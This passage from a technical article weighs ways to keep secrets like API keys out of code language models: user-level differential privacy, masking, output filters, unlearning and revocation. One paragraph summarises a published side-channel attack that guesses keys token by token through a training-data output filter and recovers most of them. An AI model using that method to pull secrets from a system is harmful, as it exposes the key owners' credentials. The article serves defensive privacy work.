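| 2 | 35.7 | 30.1 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 34.3 | 28.7 | 19.9 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 28.5 | 19.5 |

A low maximum number of emails per sender discards useful emails, and a high one requires more noise. At ε = 1, the best maximum was five, although one sender had 5,049 emails. With both methods tuned, sampling senders scored slightly better at ε = 8 (28.3 against 28.5, where lower is better). On book summaries, the two methods scored almost the same, at about 27.0, and privacy worsened the scores much less. The comparison included no run that protected single emails, so it doesn't show how much of the worsening came from protecting whole senders rather than from differential privacy in general.

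Charles and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with a 350-million-parameter model and 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Sampling users did at least as well as sampling examples in every test on this data, and the gap was widest when ε was small and a lot of computation was available. When they sampled examples, the median number of examples per user was a good limit on how many to keep from each user. Both methods beat the model without fine-tuning, so the model could learn something useful even when all of a user's examples were protected together.

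The team's ε values are suitable for comparing methods but not for promising privacy. The researchers calculated ε as if they had sampled the data randomly, when they had shuffled it, and they warn against reporting such figures for sensitive data. For a second dataset of news articles, where each website counted as a user, they also calculated ε as if there were ten times as many websites as the dataset contained.

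The paper reports that, on the news data, sampling users helped most when ε was small (stricter privacy) or the computing budget was large. But Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, list stricter privacy among the cases where sampling examples did better. A company would have to test both methods on its own code.

*Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) covers a newer family of algorithms in which some of the noise from one step cancels in later steps. The changes that adapt DP-SGD to protect whole users largely work for these algorithms too. Ganesh and colleagues write that when examples have several owners, it is unclear how to combine such noise with the benefits of random sampling.

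None of these experiments tried to extract secrets. In theory, author-level privacy reduces k to 1 for a key that one person pasted into thousands of files. But k is 3 for the messaging key, which has three authors. If a hundred readers paste the tutorial's code into their own projects, k is over a hundred again.

A still larger privacy unit, such as everyone in an organisation, would cover a key that a team shares, but it would still not cover the blogger, who works somewhere else. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that such large units make differential privacy much harder to achieve.

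### Finding and masking secrets

A company can also search for secrets and replace them with placeholders. If it masks every copy of the messaging key, the model contains no information about the key, and an attacker's chance of producing it returns to 2⁻¹²⁸. Masking barely reduces model quality, because the characters of a particular key don't help a model write code.

Finding the secrets is the hard part. Chu and colleagues used detect-secrets, a popular tool that mainly searches for known patterns, and acknowledge that relying on patterns limits its accuracy and coverage. They did not measure what share of secrets it missed. The messaging key would be hard for any such tool to detect because it has no prefix and looks like the hashes and commit identifiers common in ordinary repositories. A tool strict enough to avoid masking those hashes and identifiers will miss some keys.

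Copying makes a secret easier to find if the company searches every file for each string its detector flags. Suppose the detector has a 60% chance of recognising the key in each of the three files, and its misses are independent. It has only a 22% chance of finding all three copies, but a 94% chance of finding at least one, which lets the company search the whole collection for those 32 characters and mask them everywhere. The 94% figure is optimistic because the copies are identical, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss the others.

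Masking secrets in each file by fixed rules, without looking at any other file, preserves the differential privacy guarantee, because adding a file does not change the others. The guarantee is not preserved if a key found in one file is then masked across the whole collection, since adding that file can change many others. As with deduplication, masking across the collection can reveal that the file was present, but it removes the key.

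Chu and colleagues also discuss a method for ordinary text that treats tokens as private when the model gives them a low probability. They argue that it suits code badly because it would flag programmers' unusual variable names and might miss real keys, which follow predictable patterns. The point about variable names is convincing, but the point about keys holds only for a key's prefix or for a key the model has already memorised. A random key is about as hard to predict as text can be for a model that wasn't trained on it.

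Selective differential privacy uses a rule to mark the sensitive parts of each record, and neighbouring datasets differ only in the marked parts of one record. Training can then learn from the unmarked code without noise, which is useful because keys make up a tiny share of most programs. However, a key that the rule misses is treated as public text and has no guarantee, whereas ordinary DP-SGD would still give it the group limit. A key that the rule marks in 24 records still occupies 24 units.

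The definition that Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues proposed for the trading company's code avoids this by changing all the examples that contain a secret together. To apply it, the company has to know which examples those are, and if it knows which examples contain an API key, it could mask the key instead. The definition is more useful for secrets that the model needs to learn from, such as proprietary code.

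### Filtering the model's output

Some companies leave secrets in the training data and block the model from printing text that matches it. This filter can leak keys the model never memorised. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open models, that blocked any sequence of 20 tokens from the training data. They then added 1,000 private encryption keys to the filter's list without training the models on them.

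One attack on a filter that blocks text from the training data guessed a key one token at a time. For each guess, it repeated the guessed text in the prompt so often that the model would normally continue the pattern. If the model wrote something else, the filter had probably blocked the guess because it was correct. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. A filter that blocks anything in the format of a key, whether or not it was in the training data, would not reveal which keys were in that data, but it would miss keys without a recognisable format.

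### Unlearning

If a company discovers a secret after training, it can retrain the model without it, which is expensive, or try to change the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the secret. The second option is called machine unlearning. Chu and colleagues developed a version for code, CodeEraser, which reverses training on the secret and continues ordinary training on the code around it. Its loss is

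L = −L(secret) + γ · L(surrounding code) + λ · K

where L(·) is the ordinary language-modelling loss and K is a term that pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones on the secret and keeps them close on a separate set of harmless code. Lowering the first term makes the secret less likely.

One unlearning method was tested on samples that the models had memorised almost completely, 32 at a time. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of secret tokens that the model predicted correctly fell from 96% to 8%. Its success rate on a set of programming problems hardly changed, going from 61.1% to 61.7%. Unlearning took about 47 seconds per sample.

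Another model, CodeParrot, became noticeably worse at coding when the team removed 256 or more samples at once, so the method suits occasional requests better than a general clean-up. Removing all 939,665 samples that detect-secrets flagged in the training data would take about 17 months at 47 seconds each.

The paper's standard for successful unlearning is also too lenient for keys, because it is the same average score on unseen code that was used to define memorisation. CodeGen-350M met this standard while still getting 45% of the secret tokens right after unlearning. A model that had never seen the messaging key would get about 6% of its characters right.

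The tests prompted the model with the text that preceded each secret in its own training sample. A model might stop completing the key in config.yaml but still produce it in the context of the tutorial. Chu and colleagues varied how often the training samples were duplicated, from five copies to more than 50, but reported the effect on coding ability and not on how thoroughly the model forgot. These tests are the only evidence that CodeEraser works, and unlike differential privacy, it gives no guarantee against other attacks. For example, an attacker with the weights from before and after unlearning could look for strings whose probability had dropped sharply.

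### Revoking the credential

The developer can ask the messaging service to cancel the key and issue a new one. The model may still output the old key, but nobody can use it to send messages at the developer's expense. Revocation works however many copies exist and whichever models have memorised the key, including models the developer doesn't know about. It does not depend on ε or the detector.

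Revocation depends on the owner knowing about the leak and acting on it. GitGuardian found many old secrets still working, which suggests that a lot of owners do neither. Revoking a key may also break every program that uses it until somebody updates the program, and it cannot undo charges that an attacker has already run up. Revoking a private encryption key may not protect old messages that an attacker recorded and can still decrypt with it. A person who changes a leaked password on one website also has to change it on any others where they used it.

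Developers can replace a leaked API key, but nobody can reissue a home address or withdraw a trading algorithm that competitors have read. To protect personal data and proprietary code, the company training the model has to leave them out of the training data or use a differential privacy guarantee whose unit covers every copy.

### Combining the measures for the messaging key

The table shows several measures applied in turn to the messaging key, which initially appears in three files, each sampled twice and cut into overlapping windows. The whole table assumes VaultGemma's ε, δ, noise and sampling rate, and the last column also assumes exact random sampling.

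| Measures | Windows with the key | Limit on extraction, from ε and δ alone | Limit from the sampling and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD only | 24 | None | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Also sample each file once | 12 | 46% | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Also cut windows without overlap | 3 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | Below 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Also remove repeated substrings, keeping one | 1 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 10⁻³³ |
| Mask every copy | 0 | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ |

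The first two changes require neither a detector nor comparisons between files. They reduce k from 24 to 3, or slightly more if a window boundary splits the key. Reducing the number of copies helps less for a password that an attacker guesses one time in 10,000, because the limit on the attacker's success rate falls only from 1.9% with 24 copies to about 0.04% with one.

Masking and DP-SGD work well together because masking reduces the number of copies and DP-SGD limits the risk from any copy that masking misses. Suppose the company finds the key in config.yaml, searches for it everywhere and masks it in the library too, but the search misses the blogger's copy because it is split across two lines. If each file is sampled once and the windows don't overlap, only one window still contains the key, so the single-copy limit of about one in 9 billion applies. If the developer has also revoked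 the key, it won't work even if an attacker extracts it.
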